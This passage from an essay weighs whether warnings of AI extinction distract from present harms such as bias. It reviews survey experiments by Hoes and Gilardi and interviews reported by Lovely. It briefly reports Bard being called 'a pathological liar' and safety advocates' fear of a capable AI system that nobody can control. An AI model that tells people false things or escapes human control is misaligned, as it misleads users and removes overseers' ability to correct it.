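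This is partly a claim about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third surveyed Americans, and the second surveyed Americans and Britons. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

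The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, ratings of the immediate harms also rose slightly on the same measure, though they should have fallen if fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries.

One result did seem to show that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The third study, which was larger, found no effect.

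In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because someone who took human extinction literally would presumably rate it worse than biased software. Some participants may not have been picturing extinction, or the scale may have been too limited for them to show how much worse they thought it would be.

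The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs. They can't settle Myers West's complaint, because a survey respondent can give two problems a nine, while a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as humanlike, similarly notes that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

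Hoes and Gilardi did not test Horning's version either. They had participants read about catastrophe rather than a coming flood of AI text, and did not ask them how much of their communication was already automatic.

### Harms that share a cause

Many of the people Lovely interviewed who fear extinction replied that AI can do harm now and also end the world later. Sam Bowman, a professor who signed the 2023 extinction statement, had done research on reducing bias in AI and reviewed papers for the main AI ethics conference. Others compared the dispute to climate change, and asked whether work on long-term warming dangerously distracts from air pollution and oil spills. (Lovely discloses a past grant from EA Funds, which gets money from the leading funder of AI safety organizations.)

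The comparison with climate is useful because burning fossil fuels causes both warming and dirty air, so burning less helps with both. Lovely suggests that the shared cause in AI is competition for profit. When OpenAI's technology appeared in Bing, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, some of whom called it "a pathological liar". The immediate harm was a product that told people false things. Safety advocates fear that the same haste could produce a much more capable system that nobody can control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Lovely he didn't think developers' intentions particularly mattered under such pressure.

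Horning would recognize some of this, since he too starts from what capital does with a technology, and large firms' control of data and computing power is central to "Doom loopism". Lovely's figures also suggest that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction were competing for very few resources. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while a September 2022 estimate found only 400 full-time AI safety researchers, and the main AI ethics conference drew fewer than 900 people in 2023. These numbers are old, but they make it hard to believe that ethicists were short of money because of safety research.

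Harms that share a cause may still need different remedies. Slowing the race might help with both kinds, as might outside testing before release. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models could make the models easier to control, but it would leave the firms Horning distrusts with even more of the means of communication. Technical work on alignment would do little to address his complaint, because the chatbot that writes a condolence letter is under control and has done what its user asked.
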